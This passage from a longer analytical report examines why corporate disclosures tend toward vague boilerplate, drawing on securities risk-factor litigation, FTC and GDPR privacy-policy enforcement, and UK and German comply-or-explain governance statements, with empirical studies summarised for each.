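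In the same opinion, the court distinguished a case it had allowed to proceed in 2014 against the Chinese solar-panel maker JinkoSolar. In its prospectus, JinkoSolar described its pollution-control equipment and said that teams monitored its waste around the clock. Investors alleged that it was failing to prevent serious pollution at the time. Both companies had reassured investors about compliance while allegedly having major problems, and the main difference was that JinkoSolar had described its measures in detail.

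JinkoSolar would have faced little legal risk if its equipment had been working. But a compliance department can't always be sure that the equipment at every plant is working, so a cautious lawyer will prefer Cigna's wording.

Vague words don't always count as puffery, because courts also consider context. Executives at the cybersecurity company Forescout told analysts that sales staffing was "tracking very well" and that the company had a "very large" pipeline of deals. On their own, these phrases sound like Funko's "generally high quality". But the executives were answering detailed questions about particular sales, and they described deals as delayed when the company had allegedly lost them. The Ninth Circuit treated the phrases as a summary of specific false answers, so investors could sue over them.

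### Do longer and vaguer warnings do better in court?

Individual cases can't show how often boilerplate works, because the memorable ones may be unusual. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2018) reviews more than 500 court opinions, published between 1996 and 2015, on whether to dismiss suits over allegedly false forecasts. Judges ruled explicitly on the company's warnings in 409 of these opinions and found the warnings adequate in 264 of those, or about 65 percent.

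The researchers also counted the reasons that judges gave. Some opinions contained more than one.

| Warnings ruled adequate | Opinions | Warnings ruled inadequate | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| They met the legal requirement to warn of risks | 94 | They left out a material risk | 51 |
| They were specific or tailored | 57 | They left out facts and so became misleading | 46 |
| They included the risk that materialized | 56 | The forecast had no warning attached | 35 |
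| No clear explanation | 47 | They were vague or boilerplate | 35 |
| They were long or numerous | 30 | The risk was already happening | 20 |
| They resembled language approved earlier | 13 | | |

Judges apply the official rule against boilerplate, but they more often reject warnings for leaving something out than for being boilerplate. They sometimes treat length as evidence of quality. One judge who dismissed a suit against Motorola described the company's risk factors as "extensive and specific, extending beyond eight pages". Another approved warnings that were "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had already accepted.

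These reasons help explain why a broad warning can be useful to a company. Suppose a company faces ten equally likely problems and one of them occurs. If it described three in detail, it has a 30 percent chance of having warned about the one that occurred. A general sentence that loosely covers all ten is more likely to include the problem investors sue over, though a judge may find it too vague to count as a warning.

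For their statistical test, Cazier and colleagues used 144 lawsuits filed from 2006 onward, after risk sections became compulsory. Their tables cover 246 annual reports, because some suits concerned more than one year. They compared each company's risk section with that of the company whose business description was most similar. They measured each section's word count, its specificity (by named entities), and how much of it consisted of phrases common in the industry. They controlled for industry, year, region, financial risk and the topics discussed.

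Judges were less likely to find a company's warnings inadequate when its risk section was vaguer. Moving from the 75th to the 25th percentile of specificity lowered the chance of such a finding by 13.7 percentage points. That is a change from about 6.5 more named entities per thousand words than the closest competitor to about 5.8 fewer. The result seems to depend mainly on the names of people, places and organizations, so it isn't good evidence that judges penalize figures and dates.

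Longer sections also did better. Going from a section about 31 percent shorter than the competitor's to one about 63 percent longer lowered the chance of an adverse ruling by 7.6 percentage points. This result was weaker and fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance with controls for topics. Phrases common in the industry made no significant difference in court.

Industry-standard language made a slight difference when SEC staff reviewed filings. Of roughly 33,700 annual reports, about 1,600 (a little under 5 percent) led to a letter about risk factors. Moving from the lower to the upper quartile for industry-standard language reduced the chance of a letter by about half a percentage point, or roughly a tenth of the average rate. Length made no significant difference. Language common to all industries didn't help, so the benefit came from resembling competitors.

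This seems to contradict the SEC's own advice, and its staff do use the letters to ask for better disclosure. In a random sample of 200 letters, they made 84 requests for more specific information and 57 for an additional risk factor, but only seven for the removal of one. Cazier and colleagues suggest that staff who review many filings from one industry use the typical filing as a benchmark, so an unusual one attracts attention. The staff might then ask for details they wouldn't have thought to request from a company with standard wording. The many requests for additional risk factors also help explain why risk sections keep growing.

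The court results are less reliable than they look, because the researchers could study only cases that investors brought and judges decided. Suppose 100 companies write vague warnings and 100 write specific ones. Investors sue 40 of the companies with vague warnings, and judges find the warnings inadequate in 10 of those cases, or 25 percent. Specific warnings discourage all but the strongest claims, so investors sue only 15 of the other companies, and judges rule against six, or 40 percent. Specific warnings would look worse in court, even though only six of the companies that wrote them lost, compared with 10 of the others. The study cannot rule out this pattern, and McClane's finding that prospectuses with more copied text were somewhat more likely to attract lawsuits gives it some support.

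The sample is also small for a model with so many controls, and reports from the same lawsuit share a single ruling. The software scored entire risk sections, but a judge considers the warnings relevant to one forecast. A company whose section is vague overall might still describe the crucial risk precisely. Cazier and colleagues say that the relationship may not be causal, since the vaguer sections could have been better in ways they didn't measure.

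Their study is therefore reasonable evidence that vague warnings don't usually hurt a company once it is in court, and weaker evidence that vagueness helps it win. Either conclusion conflicts with what judges and legislators say about boilerplate. A drafter can copy wording that received a favorable ruling without proof that its vagueness caused the ruling. In the 2021 published version of the study, Cazier and colleagues found that after a judge approved a company's risk language, other companies in its industry borrowed that language more often. Judges' rulings on risk factors also led those companies to lengthen their own risk sections.

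## Privacy policies under FTC deception enforcement and the GDPR

Lawyers who draft risk factors can copy wording that a judge has approved, but those who draft privacy policies in the United States have few rulings to copy because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, settles nearly all of its privacy cases. They read the settlements instead, many of which concern promises that companies failed to keep. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lists what a privacy notice must contain, and regulators can fine a company for a vague notice.

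### Promises that nobody required

In 1998 about 2 percent of websites had a privacy notice, but by 2001 nearly all of the most popular commercial sites did. As Solove and Hartzog explain in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), most companies published these policies voluntarily, partly to persuade Congress that it didn't need to regulate them. Some early promises were quite definite. In 1999 AOL told visitors to its website that it did not give outside companies their names, addresses, phone numbers, or information about their individual visits.

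Congress required privacy notices in a few industries, including finance, where companies can now use a standard federal form. A California law in force since 2004 requires commercial websites to post a privacy policy, and according to *Privacy Policies over Time* (Amos, Acar and colleagues, 2021), it quickly became in effect a national requirement. But most American companies were still largely free to choose what to promise.

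The FTC's power comes from Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement, omission or other conduct that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to the consumer's detriment. A broken privacy promise fits this definition easily. But the FTC initially seemed to have nothing to enforce if a company outside the specially regulated industries had no privacy policy.

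Customers can't sue under Section 5, and they have had little success with other claims. After September 11, 2001, several airlines gave passenger records to the federal government. Passengers sued, arguing that the airlines' privacy policies were contracts and that the airlines had broken them. These claims failed, mainly because the passengers could not show any loss. One court also said that "broad statements of company policy" don't generally create a contract. Similar reasoning protects puffery in securities cases.

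### From promise to penalty at Google

Google's dealings with the FTC show how a promise in a privacy policy can eventually lead to a fine. In February 2010 Google launched Buzz, a social network built into Gmail. Google's privacy policy had said the company would ask for consent before using people's information for a purpose other than the one it was collected for. According to the FTC, Google used information from Gmail to set up Buzz without asking.

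In a case like this, FTC staff investigate and draft a complaint and a proposed order. The company can contest the charges or accept the order without admitting liability. If it accepts, the FTC normally invites public comments for 30 days before deciding whether to make the order final. Google accepted, and the order became final in October 2011. It banned Google from misrepresenting how it protected users' information and required it to run a comprehensive privacy program and hire independent professionals to assess the program for 20 years.

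Google paid no fine at this stage, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first violation of Section 5. But at the time, a company that broke an FTC order could be fined up to $16,000 per violation.

In the next case, Google had told users of Apple's Safari browser that the default settings would block its advertising cookies. The FTC alleged that Google had bypassed those settings and placed the cookies anyway. Because the 2011 order banned this kind of misstatement, the FTC could now seek a penalty, and Google agreed in 2012 to pay $22.5 million. One commissioner dissented because the settlement let Google deny liability.

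Google's penalty was the FTC's largest for privacy up to then, but the company's revenue the previous year had been $37.9 billion, which equals the amount of the penalty about every five hours. Solove and Hartzog counted more than 170 privacy settlements, and Google's was the only one with a civil fine based solely on a Section 5 violation that breached an earlier order.

Later penalties could be much larger. Dishman (2021) describes Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the FTC in 2019, after an investigation into whether the company had broken the FTC's 2012 order against it. The investigation began after news of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, which also led to the shareholder suit over Facebook's risk warnings.

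In the earlier model, the penalty F for breaking a specific promise is therefore low the first time and potentially enormous after that. Even a first order is a burden, though. Solove and Hartzog found that 86 of the 154 orders they analyzed had 20-year terms, and they think companies fear the long and demanding audits. Their post about Snapchat's 2014 settlement, republished as *The Anatomy of an FTC Privacy and Data Security Consent Order* (2014), responded to a New York Times columnist who considered such orders too weak. The settlement required Snapchat to accept an independent monitor for 20 years.

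The FTC has continued to bring these cases. In 2025 it finalized an order against the web-hosting company GoDaddy, which it had accused of misleading customers about its data security. GoDaddy had to set up a security program and hire an outside assessor, but it paid no fine.

### How settlements became a body of law

Solove and Hartzog mainly argue that FTC settlements work much like common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case. Legally, an order binds only the company that signs it, but the FTC publishes its complaints and orders, keeps them fairly consistent, and intends other companies to learn from them. Privacy lawyers read them word by word and warn clients against similar conduct.

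The FTC needs this effect because it can pursue so few companies. When Solove and Hartzog were writing, it had filed just over 170 privacy complaints since 1997, about ten a year, and its main privacy division had 46 people.

Over time, the FTC's cases gave some vague promises more exact meanings. The FTC alleged that ValueClick, an online marketing company, had promised adequate security but protected data with homemade encryption based on "a simple alphabetic substitution system". The FTC could judge that promise against existing industry-standard methods. Vague wording therefore protects companies less in such cases than it protected Cigna, whose general statements about compliance a court dismissed as puffery.

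Accurate wording doesn't always protect a company either. The retailer Sears offered customers software that tracked much of what they did online, but described the full extent only in a long license agreement. The FTC treated this as deceptive because customers were unlikely to notice the description. In other cases the FTC has relied on user manuals, pop-up windows and privacy settings as well as the privacy policy.

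Solove and Hartzog describe a shift in FTC enforcement from broken promises to broken expectations. In a survey they cite, 75 percent of Americans wrongly believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other websites and companies. A company can reassure many customers just by having a link labeled "privacy policy", whatever the policy allows. Solove and Hartzog suggest that the FTC could go beyond its existing requirements and make companies take reasonable steps to correct such mistakes.

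Critics quoted by Solove and Hartzog complain that the FTC chooses its cases unpredictably and that its settlements give companies too little guidance. Settlements are also weaker evidence of the law than judgments, since a company may settle to avoid publicity even if it could have won.

LabMD, a medical testing company, refused to settle with the FTC and challenged its order in court. In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the order because it required a reasonable security program without specifying what LabMD had to do or stop doing. The judges thought no court could enforce a command that vague. A company's own promise to have "reasonable security" could be hard to enforce for the same reason, unless the regulator can point to a standard as definite as the one in the ValueClick case.

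### A regulator that can fine vagueness

The GDPR applies whether or not a company has promised anything. A company must tell people, among other things, who controls their data, why it is collecting the data, who will receive it, how long it will keep it and what rights they have. If it got the data from somebody else, it must also say what kinds of data it has and where the data came from. Article 12 requires all this to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible", and in clear and plain language. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

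If an American company writes "we may share your information with partners to improve our services", the statement is true whether or not the company shares anything. Under the GDPR, the same sentence could bring a fine because readers can't tell from it what the company does.

In transparency guidelines finalized in 2018, EU data-protection authorities told companies to avoid qualifiers such as "may", "might", "some", "often" and "possible". One of their examples of poor practice was a statement that a company may use personal data to develop new services, because readers can't tell what the services are or how the data will help. They preferred a sentence in which a retailer says that it will keep a customer's shopping history and use it to suggest other products. Under the guidelines, companies that use indefinite language should be able to show why they couldn't avoid it.

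In January 2019 the CNIL, France's data-protection authority, fined Google €50 million. It found that Google had spread essential information across several documents, so that users sometimes needed five or six steps to reach it. Google had also described too generically why it processed data and which data it used for those purposes. The fine also covered invalid consent to personalized advertising, so it isn't possible to say how much was for vagueness. France's highest administrative court upheld the decision in 2020. Google was fined partly for vagueness after having paid another regulator over a definite statement that was allegedly false.

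Ireland's regulator fined WhatsApp €225 million in 2021 for failing to explain properly how it used people's data, including what it shared with other Facebook companies. The regulator had proposed €30 million to €50 million, but the board of EU data-protection authorities required it to increase the amount. WhatsApp then published a more detailed policy for European users and said that its handling of their data hadn't changed. It also challenged the board's decision in the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in 2022 without deciding whether the board was right about WhatsApp's privacy notice, and WhatsApp appealed.

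The GDPR's two demands conflict, because a company that explains every purpose, recipient and retention period will find it hard to be concise. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the duty to inform customers for companies that have a simple relationship with them and use little data. These companies could leave out information that customers probably already have, though generally not if they pass the data to others.

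### Policies got longer and covered more

Amos and colleagues collected 1,071,488 English-language privacy policies from more than 130,000 websites, using copies saved by the Internet Archive. After removing duplicates and other unsuitable documents, they analyzed about 910,000. The median length grew from 876 words in early 2009 to 1,522 in late 2019. This is an increase of about 74 percent, although they call it a doubling.

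Policies also became harder to read. The median policy's Flesch-Kincaid grade level, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the years of US schooling a reader needs, rose from 11.9 in 2000 to 13.2 in 2019, or from the last year of high school to college level. The formula has much the same weaknesses as the Fog index, but it is at least consistent over time.

Privacy policies had been getting longer for years before the GDPR, and they grew faster once it arrived. In the first half of 2018, policies that used phrases associated with the regulation had gained an average of 136 lines since their previous version, compared with 15 lines for other policies. This comparison slightly exaggerates the GDPR's effect, because a company that adds a lot of text is more likely to include one of the phrases, but the timing is strong evidence of a link.

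Martin Degeling and colleagues found similar growth in policies on the most popular websites in EU countries. According to a summary by Amos and colleagues, the median policy grew from 2,145 words in 2016 to 3,044 in 2018. Isabel Wagner also found that privacy policies became longer and harder to read between 1996 and 2021, though companies described somewhat less data collection after the GDPR.

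*The Privacy Policy Landscape After the GDPR* (Linden, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2018) is the most detailed study of what companies added. It compared versions of 6,278 policies from before and after the regulation, 3,084 from sites popular in EU countries and 3,592 from sites around the world, with some policies in both groups. Software called Polisis divided each policy into passages and labeled each passage by subject, such as data security or sharing with third parties.

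The share of EU policies that discussed how long the company kept data rose by 52 percent, and the share that explained how users could see, correct or delete their data rose by 21 percent. In the worldwide group, the increases were 31 and 13 percent. Most policies already covered what the company collected and shared, so coverage of those subjects changed little.

| | EU policies | Worldwide policies |
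|---|---|---|
| Average words before the GDPR | 1,936 | 1,709 |
| Average words after | 2,621 | 2,140 |
| Average words per sentence before | 53.2 | 42.5 |
| Average words per sentence after | 50.5 | 43.8 |
| Policies newly meeting a disclosure requirement | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Policies no longer meeting one | 10.3% | 7.1% |
| Policies more specific about a practice | 25.2% | 19.4% |
| Policies less specific about a practice | 22.7% | 17.8% |

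The percentages in the table are averages over seven disclosure requirements from a checklist by the UK's data-protection regulator, and over eight measures of specificity. After the GDPR, an average of 59.3 percent of EU policies met each requirement. They did worst on data obtained from third parties, where only 41.3 percent identified the kinds of data involved.

Sentences remained extremely long, so the demand for plain language seems to have had little effect on the prose. Linden and colleagues showed screenshots of policies to 470 people, who rated the newer EU versions as somewhat more attractive and cleaner in layout. But the researchers had asked participants not to read the text, so the ratings don't measure whether the policies had become easier to understand.

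More recent reviews haven't found an improvement. *Natural Language Processing of Privacy Policies* (2025) concludes that policies have grown longer and more complex as companies try to comply with several sets of rules, some of which were meant to make policies easier to understand. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025), a study of AI providers' policies, cites several recent studies that still found problems with readability and vagueness.

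### Whether they became more precise

Linden and colleagues measured specificity by asking whether a passage on a given practice gave the relevant detail. "We collect your personal information" covers data collection, but "We collect your health data" specifies the type. For most practices their score was

specificity = 1 − (passages without the detail ÷ all passages on the practice).

As with annual reports, adding general text can lower the score even if a company keeps every detail. A policy scores 0.75 if three of its four passages about data collection name the type of data, and 0.60 if the company then adds a fifth that doesn't.

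After the GDPR, the Human Rights Campaign, an American advocacy group, added a passage to its privacy policy about releasing information when the law required it or to protect people's safety, but didn't specify what kind of information. Linden and colleagues think that many policies became less specific because companies were trying to cover more practices.

Other companies gave new details. The obituary website Legacy.com had listed examples of information it "may collect", such as names and credit card numbers. In its later policy, the company explained that it collected names, email addresses and passwords when people registered.

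Slightly more policies became more specific than less specific (a difference of 2.5 percentage points in the EU group), but the researchers did not check the specificity scores against human readers. They did check their measures of coverage and compliance on 15 policies, where the software disagreed with experts only slightly more often than the experts disagreed with one another.

Data retention provides the clearest evidence that a policy can cover a subject without being precise about it. More than 58 percent of the policies that improved their coverage of retention were still not fully specific about why the company kept the data. A regulator can easily see whether a notice has a section on retention, but has to read the section to find out whether it is informative.

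Some companies also withdrew promises. Before the GDPR, the subscription website OnlyFans told users it would notify them of material changes to how it treated their information. Linden and colleagues found no similar statement afterwards. They found that 11.7 percent of policies stopped meeting the requirement to notify people of changes, the largest such share among the seven disclosure requirements. The New York Times, by contrast, added a promise of at least 30 days' notice of significant changes.

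Companies may have dropped this commitment because they feared breaking it. But the GDPR requires companies to tell people before using their data for a new purpose, so deleting the promise wouldn't remove the duty. Some of the lost statements may also have moved to another page, or the software may have missed them.

Vague phrases appeared in a larger share of policies over the longer period that Amos and colleagues studied. The share containing "may include" rose by 24 percentage points from its lowest point to its highest, and the share containing "may collect" rose by 22. Longer policies are more likely to contain any given phrase, so these increases don't prove that the average sentence became vaguer. Amos and colleagues say only that policies may be becoming more ambiguous.

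"May" is sometimes a fair description. A company that collects phone numbers only from customers who call it can reasonably write that it "may collect" them, although saying when would be clearer. *Ambiguity in Privacy Policies and the Impact of Regulation* (Reidenberg, Bhatia and colleagues, 2016) scores ambiguity more finely, sorting vague terms into four groups: unclear conditions ("as necessary"), generalizations ("typically"), words of possibility ("may") and indefinite quantities ("some"). The scores were designed partly to test whether government-mandated notices are less ambiguous than those companies write for the market.

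Reidenberg's concern was partly legal. According to the description of a talk he gave at CITP, Princeton's technology policy center, privacy policies without clear statements "would provide no enforceable declarations". This is a particular problem for deception law because the regulator usually needs a statement to compare with what the company did.

Newer studies score separate qualities of a privacy policy. *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) uses a large language model to rate 10,000 website policies for completeness, transparency, commitment to protecting users and emphasis on the company's own uses of data. A policy with a section on every required topic could do well on completeness and badly on the rest.

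### Silence and broken promises

A policy's length and vagueness do not show whether it is true. Amos and colleagues compared their policies with earlier measurements of tracking on websites. Companies disclosed cookies about as often as they used them, but disclosed web beacons, tiny hidden images that can report a visit to an advertiser, much less often. Researchers had detected beacons on 94.6 percent of the 10,000 most popular sites, while only 25.8 percent of policies in 2019 mentioned them. Some of the gap could arise because the policies came from a wider range of sites, or because companies described beacons in other terms, but it is too large to dismiss. Policies also mentioned companies such as Google and Facebook far less often than those companies' trackers appeared.

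This fits the incentive to say less when companies are liable mainly for what they say. The FTC can challenge a misleading omission, as it did with Sears, but it would first have to find the tracker. Many site owners also install advertising code written by other companies and may not know everything it does.

Companies also make careless promises. In *Self-Regulation and Competition in Privacy Policies*, Marotta-Wurgler (2016) examined 249 policies and found that 27 percent claimed to comply with a specific set of outside guidelines. Those policies generally didn't meet the guidelines' requirements. Such a claim is precise enough for the FTC to check by comparing the policy with the guidelines, so fear of enforcement evidently didn't make these companies careful.

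*SoK* (2026), a review of 126 papers, describes a similar problem within single documents. A software tool called PolicyLint found contradictions in 14.2 percent of the policies of 11,430 Android apps. For example, a company might write that it never shares email addresses and later that it shares account details with advertisers. No lawyer who feared a deception case would do this on purpose, so it is more likely that somebody combined passages from different templates.

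Consumers may give companies little reason to write more specific policies. In *Is Privacy Policy Language Irrelevant to Consumers?*, Strahilevitz and Kugler (2016) ran two experiments in which large samples of Americans read short excerpts from the policies of Facebook, Google and Yahoo. Participants were randomly assigned either vague or explicit language about the same disputed practices. Many read the excerpts closely, but the two groups did not differ in whether they thought agreeing to the policy would allow the practices. In the earlier model, this would make B, the benefit of being specific, close to zero, at least with ordinary customers. Regulators, journalists and privacy groups read policies more carefully.

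### How much liability explains

The American evidence can't isolate the effect of the FTC's deception cases, because nearly every large consumer company faced the same risk throughout the period. Policies became longer and used "may" more often while the FTC was enforcing promises, as the theory of adherence liability predicts. But companies were also collecting more data and sharing it with more partners, and some were adapting to new state and foreign laws. Marotta-Wurgler's paper *Understanding Privacy Policies* concludes that market forces shape policies as much as regulation does.

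The GDPR offers a better before-and-after comparison, though not a clean one. In Linden and colleagues' study, EU policies gained about 685 words on average and worldwide policies about 431, a difference of roughly 254. The regulation's true effect on length is probably larger, because it also affected the worldwide group. Many companies outside Europe have European users and must comply too, and 398 policies appeared in both groups.

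It is harder to tell which part of the GDPR caused the changes, because the list of required topics, the plain-language rule, the new user rights and the larger fines all took effect on the same day. The gains were greatest on topics that the law specifically required and many companies had ignored, so the list probably mattered a great deal. To explain how long it keeps data, a company has to add some text, even if it doesn't fear being sued.

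The threat of fines may have made companies take the list more seriously. More than 45 percent of the policies that Linden and colleagues studied changed between March and July 2018, well before the CNIL fined Google. No regulator had yet shown how it would punish a vague notice under the new rules, so those companies were responding to the law and to penalties they expected.

Differences between regulators provide some evidence that enforcement matters. In Germany, where each state has its own data-protection authority, companies complied better with the GDPR's less precise requirements when their regulator had more resources. Larger companies, which may attract more scrutiny, also did better on readability. But German policies in general did not become more readable after the GDPR, and some became harder to read.

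## Comply-or-explain statements on corporate governance

Companies can face lawsuits over their risk factors and fines over their privacy policies. British companies face much less legal risk when they explain why they have departed from the UK Corporate Governance Code, a set of standards for boards of directors on matters such as who sits on the board and how it sets executives' pay. Yet many of these explanations are generic too.

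### How the UK rule works

The comply-or-explain approach dates from 1992, when the Cadbury Committee drew up a code for British boards after a series of corporate scandals. The committee let companies depart from individual rules if they gave reasons, because it didn't want to impose identical arrangements on all of them. More than fifty countries later adopted codes of this kind.

The current Code contains broad principles and more exact provisions. The UK Listing Rules require companies to apply the principles, one of which is that directors must act with integrity. Companies can either comply with each provision or explain why they haven't. One provision is that the same person shouldn't be both chair and chief executive. If the founder of the manufacturer beside the river holds both jobs, the company can keep this arrangement as long as it reports that it hasn't followed the provision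 and gives a reason.

No official has to approve a company's reason for departing from the Code. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which writes the Code, leaves that judgment to shareholders. If they find the reason unconvincing, they can question the directors, vote against them or sell their shares. In theory, enough selling would lower the share price and push the board to reconsider. The FRC also reviews a sample of annual reports each year. Its *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) named several companies as good examples, but paraphrased a weak explanation without identifying the company.

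A company that departs from the governance code without giving a reason breaks the Listing Rules. If it writes that "the board believes this arrangement is in the best interests of shareholders", it has given a reason, though a vague one, and probably nothing will happen unless shareholders object. The company could still get into legal trouble for a false statement, but such a vague statement of what the board believes carries little risk.

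German boards make a more formal declaration. Under the Stock Corporation Act, they must state each year that the company has followed the German code's recommendations and will continue to, or list the exceptions. *Applying 'Comply-or-Explain'* (Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts, 2009) notes that, at the time of the study, the code called for companies to give reasons but the statute didn't require them. The Netherlands has also embedded its code in law. *The Dutch corporate governance code and its monitoring* describes official monitoring that publishes totals across companies, which show trends but don't expose a company with a poor explanation.

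### Missing and generic explanations in Britain

*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2005) examined the governance statements of 245 nonfinancial companies from the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized British companies. It checked whether each company complied with eight provisions between 1998 and 2004. Companies complied in 8,712 of the 10,288 observations, or about 85 percent. Average compliance rose from 77 percent to 91 percent over the period.

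That left 1,576 departures, and companies gave no explanation for 17 percent of them. The researchers classed the other explanations as specific if they contained verifiable facts about the company's circumstances, and as general if they didn't. For example, in 1998 BBA had no senior independent director, a board member, other than the chair, to whom people can take concerns. It explained that three new non-executive directors had joined within the past year and that the board needed time to settle. Reuters didn't have one in 1999 either, but said only that it considered the appointment "unnecessary at present".

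More than 40 percent of departures from this provision came with a specific explanation, compared with about 20 percent for most other provisions. Roughly, companies complied with a typical provision 90 times out of 100. Of the ten departures, they explained two well, explained six badly and left two unexplained.

Even these figures may overstate how well the companies explained themselves, because the researchers didn't judge whether a specific reason was a good one. GlaxoSmithKline gave its executives two years' notice when the Code favored one year or less, and said it needed to protect its intellectual property and offer competitive pay. The researchers counted this as a specific explanation, but a shareholder could reasonably have found it self-serving.

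Companies rarely improved their explanations, and most kept the same one each year until they began to comply. The share of specific explanations rose after 2001 mainly because companies with poor explanations started complying sooner than the others. Suppose ten companies depart from a provision and two of them give specific explanations. If four of the other eight then comply, the share of specific explanations rises from 20 to 33 percent without any company writing a better one.

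### Types of explanation in the UK and Germany

Seidl and colleagues used finer categories to compare 129 British and 128 German companies, all among the largest on their stock exchanges. They found 708 departures in statements published in 2006. Two of the researchers sorted the explanations independently and then discussed their differences. Full compliance was reported by 52 percent of the British companies and 14 percent of the German ones.

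The table combines some of the study's narrower categories, and the percentages are rounded.

| What the company wrote about a departure | UK | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Reported it without a reason | 15% | 39% |
| Described what it did instead, without a reason | 17% | 8% |
| Gave an empty reason | 9% | 9% |
| Objected to the provision itself | 7% | 19% |
| Cited its circumstances, such as its size or a director's resignation | 52% | 22% |
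| Other or unclear | 1% | 3% |

An empty reason looks like an explanation but contains no information. The German company CeWe Color, for instance, justified departing from the governance code by saying that it wanted to maintain its existing practice.

Companies that objected to a provision gave a real reason, but often one that any other company could have given. Many German companies rejected a recommendation that directors pay part of any claim on their liability insurance, and rejecting it was also in the directors' interest. Such objections can still help the people who write the code. British companies persistently refused to keep their chairs off the committee that sets executives' pay, and the Code's drafters eventually changed the rule.

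The legal difference between the countries may help explain why German companies so often gave no reason. But companies in both countries gave empty reasons about equally often, so a duty to explain may reduce silence without improving the explanations. This comparison is only suggestive, because the German companies were generally smaller, had less experience with a code and were more likely to have a controlling shareholder.

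The British explanations seem better in this study than in Arcot and colleagues'. Seidl and colleagues looked at larger companies and didn't require an explanation to contain verifiable details. Nearly a quarter of the British explanations also cited temporary circumstances, such as a director leaving early, which a company can easily describe without embarrassment. A later version of the study, *Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle* (2013), analyzed the explanations as tactics for making a company's choices seem legitimate.

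### The FRC's recent reviews

In 2015 the FRC's chairman, Sir Win Bischoff, said that 94 percent of companies had complied with all, or all but one or two, of the Code's provisions the year before. He also announced that the FRC would scrutinize explanations (Hinks, 2015, *More scrutiny on the way for 'comply or explain'*).

Departures have become less common since then. The FRC found 73 companies with at least one departure in its 2022 review, 63 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and 25 in 2025, when it sampled 100 companies at random. The FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024) attributes the 2024 fall mainly to pensions. Under the Code, companies should align executives' pension contributions with those of other staff, and many had needed time to move away from older contracts. Much of the fall therefore seems to reflect changes in companies' practices, but it is little evidence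 of whether the remaining explanations had improved.

In its 2025 review, the FRC found some explanations clear and detailed and others narrow. Eight companies departed from the provision calling for an outside review of the board's performance at least every three years. The FRC paraphrased one weak explanation, in which the company said it considered an anonymous questionnaire sufficient. The FRC wanted such companies to say when their last outside review took place, why they had not held another, and what they planned for the next.

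It also supplied a stronger example, in which the company had put off an outside review due in 2021 because its board kept changing, and had held internal reviews in 2022, 2023 and 2024. It would decide during 2025 how to conduct the next one, "taking all relevant factors at the time into account". The dates and reasons make this explanation much more informative, and it would score well on a count of named entities, but the company still hadn't promised an outside review.

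Explanations can also leave out what matters most to shareholders. Two companies in the sample had no formal internal audit function, the staff or contractors who check a company's own controls. Both said they were too small to need one but did not describe how they checked their controls instead, although the Code specifically asks for this.

The FRC also found boilerplate where companies described how they followed the Code and so had no departure to explain. It gave the example "People are central to our success" and complained that some companies repeated the Code's language without adding anything. Most companies mentioned embedding their culture, but many did so generically, and most of the sample gave little idea of what directors did to promote it.

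### Why companies write generic text without much liability

Fear of liability doesn't explain the results in Britain well. A missing explanation is easy to spot and breaks the Listing Rules, so a company worried about being punished for an omission would at least write a sentence. For 17 percent of the departures in Arcot and colleagues' data, companies gave no explanation at all. Fear of saying something false doesn't fit much better. Reuters could have given a checkable fact about its board, as BBA did, with very little legal risk. Liability may still make text vaguer elsewhere, but companies evidently write generic text even when they face little of it.

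Investors may not read the explanations. Arcot and colleagues tested this by comparing the share returns of companies that complied or gave specific explanations with those of companies that departed from the code with a general explanation or none. The first group returned about 5 percent more per year. The difference was more than 12 percent after they adjusted for company size and the ratio of accounting value to market value. Companies that departed but gave specific explanations did about as well as those that complied.

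If investors had recognized poor explanations as a warning sign, they would have sold those shares early, and the later difference in returns should have shrunk. The researchers concluded that share prices had not fully reflected the information. But they did not adjust for momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well, though they thought it was likely to matter. A difference of 12 percent per year also seems too large to attribute to governance alone.

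The supermarket chain Morrison offers more direct evidence of inattention. It had no non-executive directors and departed from six of the eight provisions, explaining these departures poorly or not at all. Shareholders apparently didn't object while the business did well. After buying its rival Safeway in 2004, Morrison issued the first profit warning in its 106-year history, and three more soon followed. Shareholders then pressed for new directors, and Morrison appointed its first non-executive director in March 2005 and four more by September. A better explanation in the annual report would hardly have satisfied shareholders by then.

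But investors can't have ignored the governance statements completely, or companies would have had little reason to comply more often. They may have counted departures without considering the reasons. The chairman of the publisher Informa complained in 2005 that some shareholder organizations ignored explanations or criticized companies for failing to tick every box. *Flexible or Not?*, a working paper on Britain and Germany by Sanderson, Seidl and colleagues (2010), reports that real and imagined pressure had created a norm of full compliance. *The Limits of Flexible Regulation*, by Sanderson, Seidl and Roberts, also found that large companies felt considerable pressure to be seen to comply fully. *Uniformity as response to soft law*, a study of 126 listed Dutch companies, found that they largely complied with their national code, possibly because they feared for their reputations.

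In the earlier model, this kind of pressure makes the benefit of a specific explanation very small. A company that will lose a point for any departure has a reason to comply but no reason to spend time on wording an explanation. This fits Arcot and colleagues' finding that companies usually moved straight from a poor explanation to compliance. The FRC was more hopeful in *What constitutes an explanation under 'comply or explain'?* (2012), its report on meetings between companies and investors, where it argued that even shareholders who tick boxes are less likely to reject a strong explanation. The FRC was also trying to persuade the European authorities not to introduce more prescriptive rules, so it had an interest in showing that the system could work.

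Roberts, Sanderson and colleagues (2020) argue in *The UK Corporate Governance Code Principle of 'Comply or Explain'* that visible compliance is not a reliable measure of a board's effectiveness. A company that gives up a sensible arrangement to avoid explaining it may look better to investors but be worse run.

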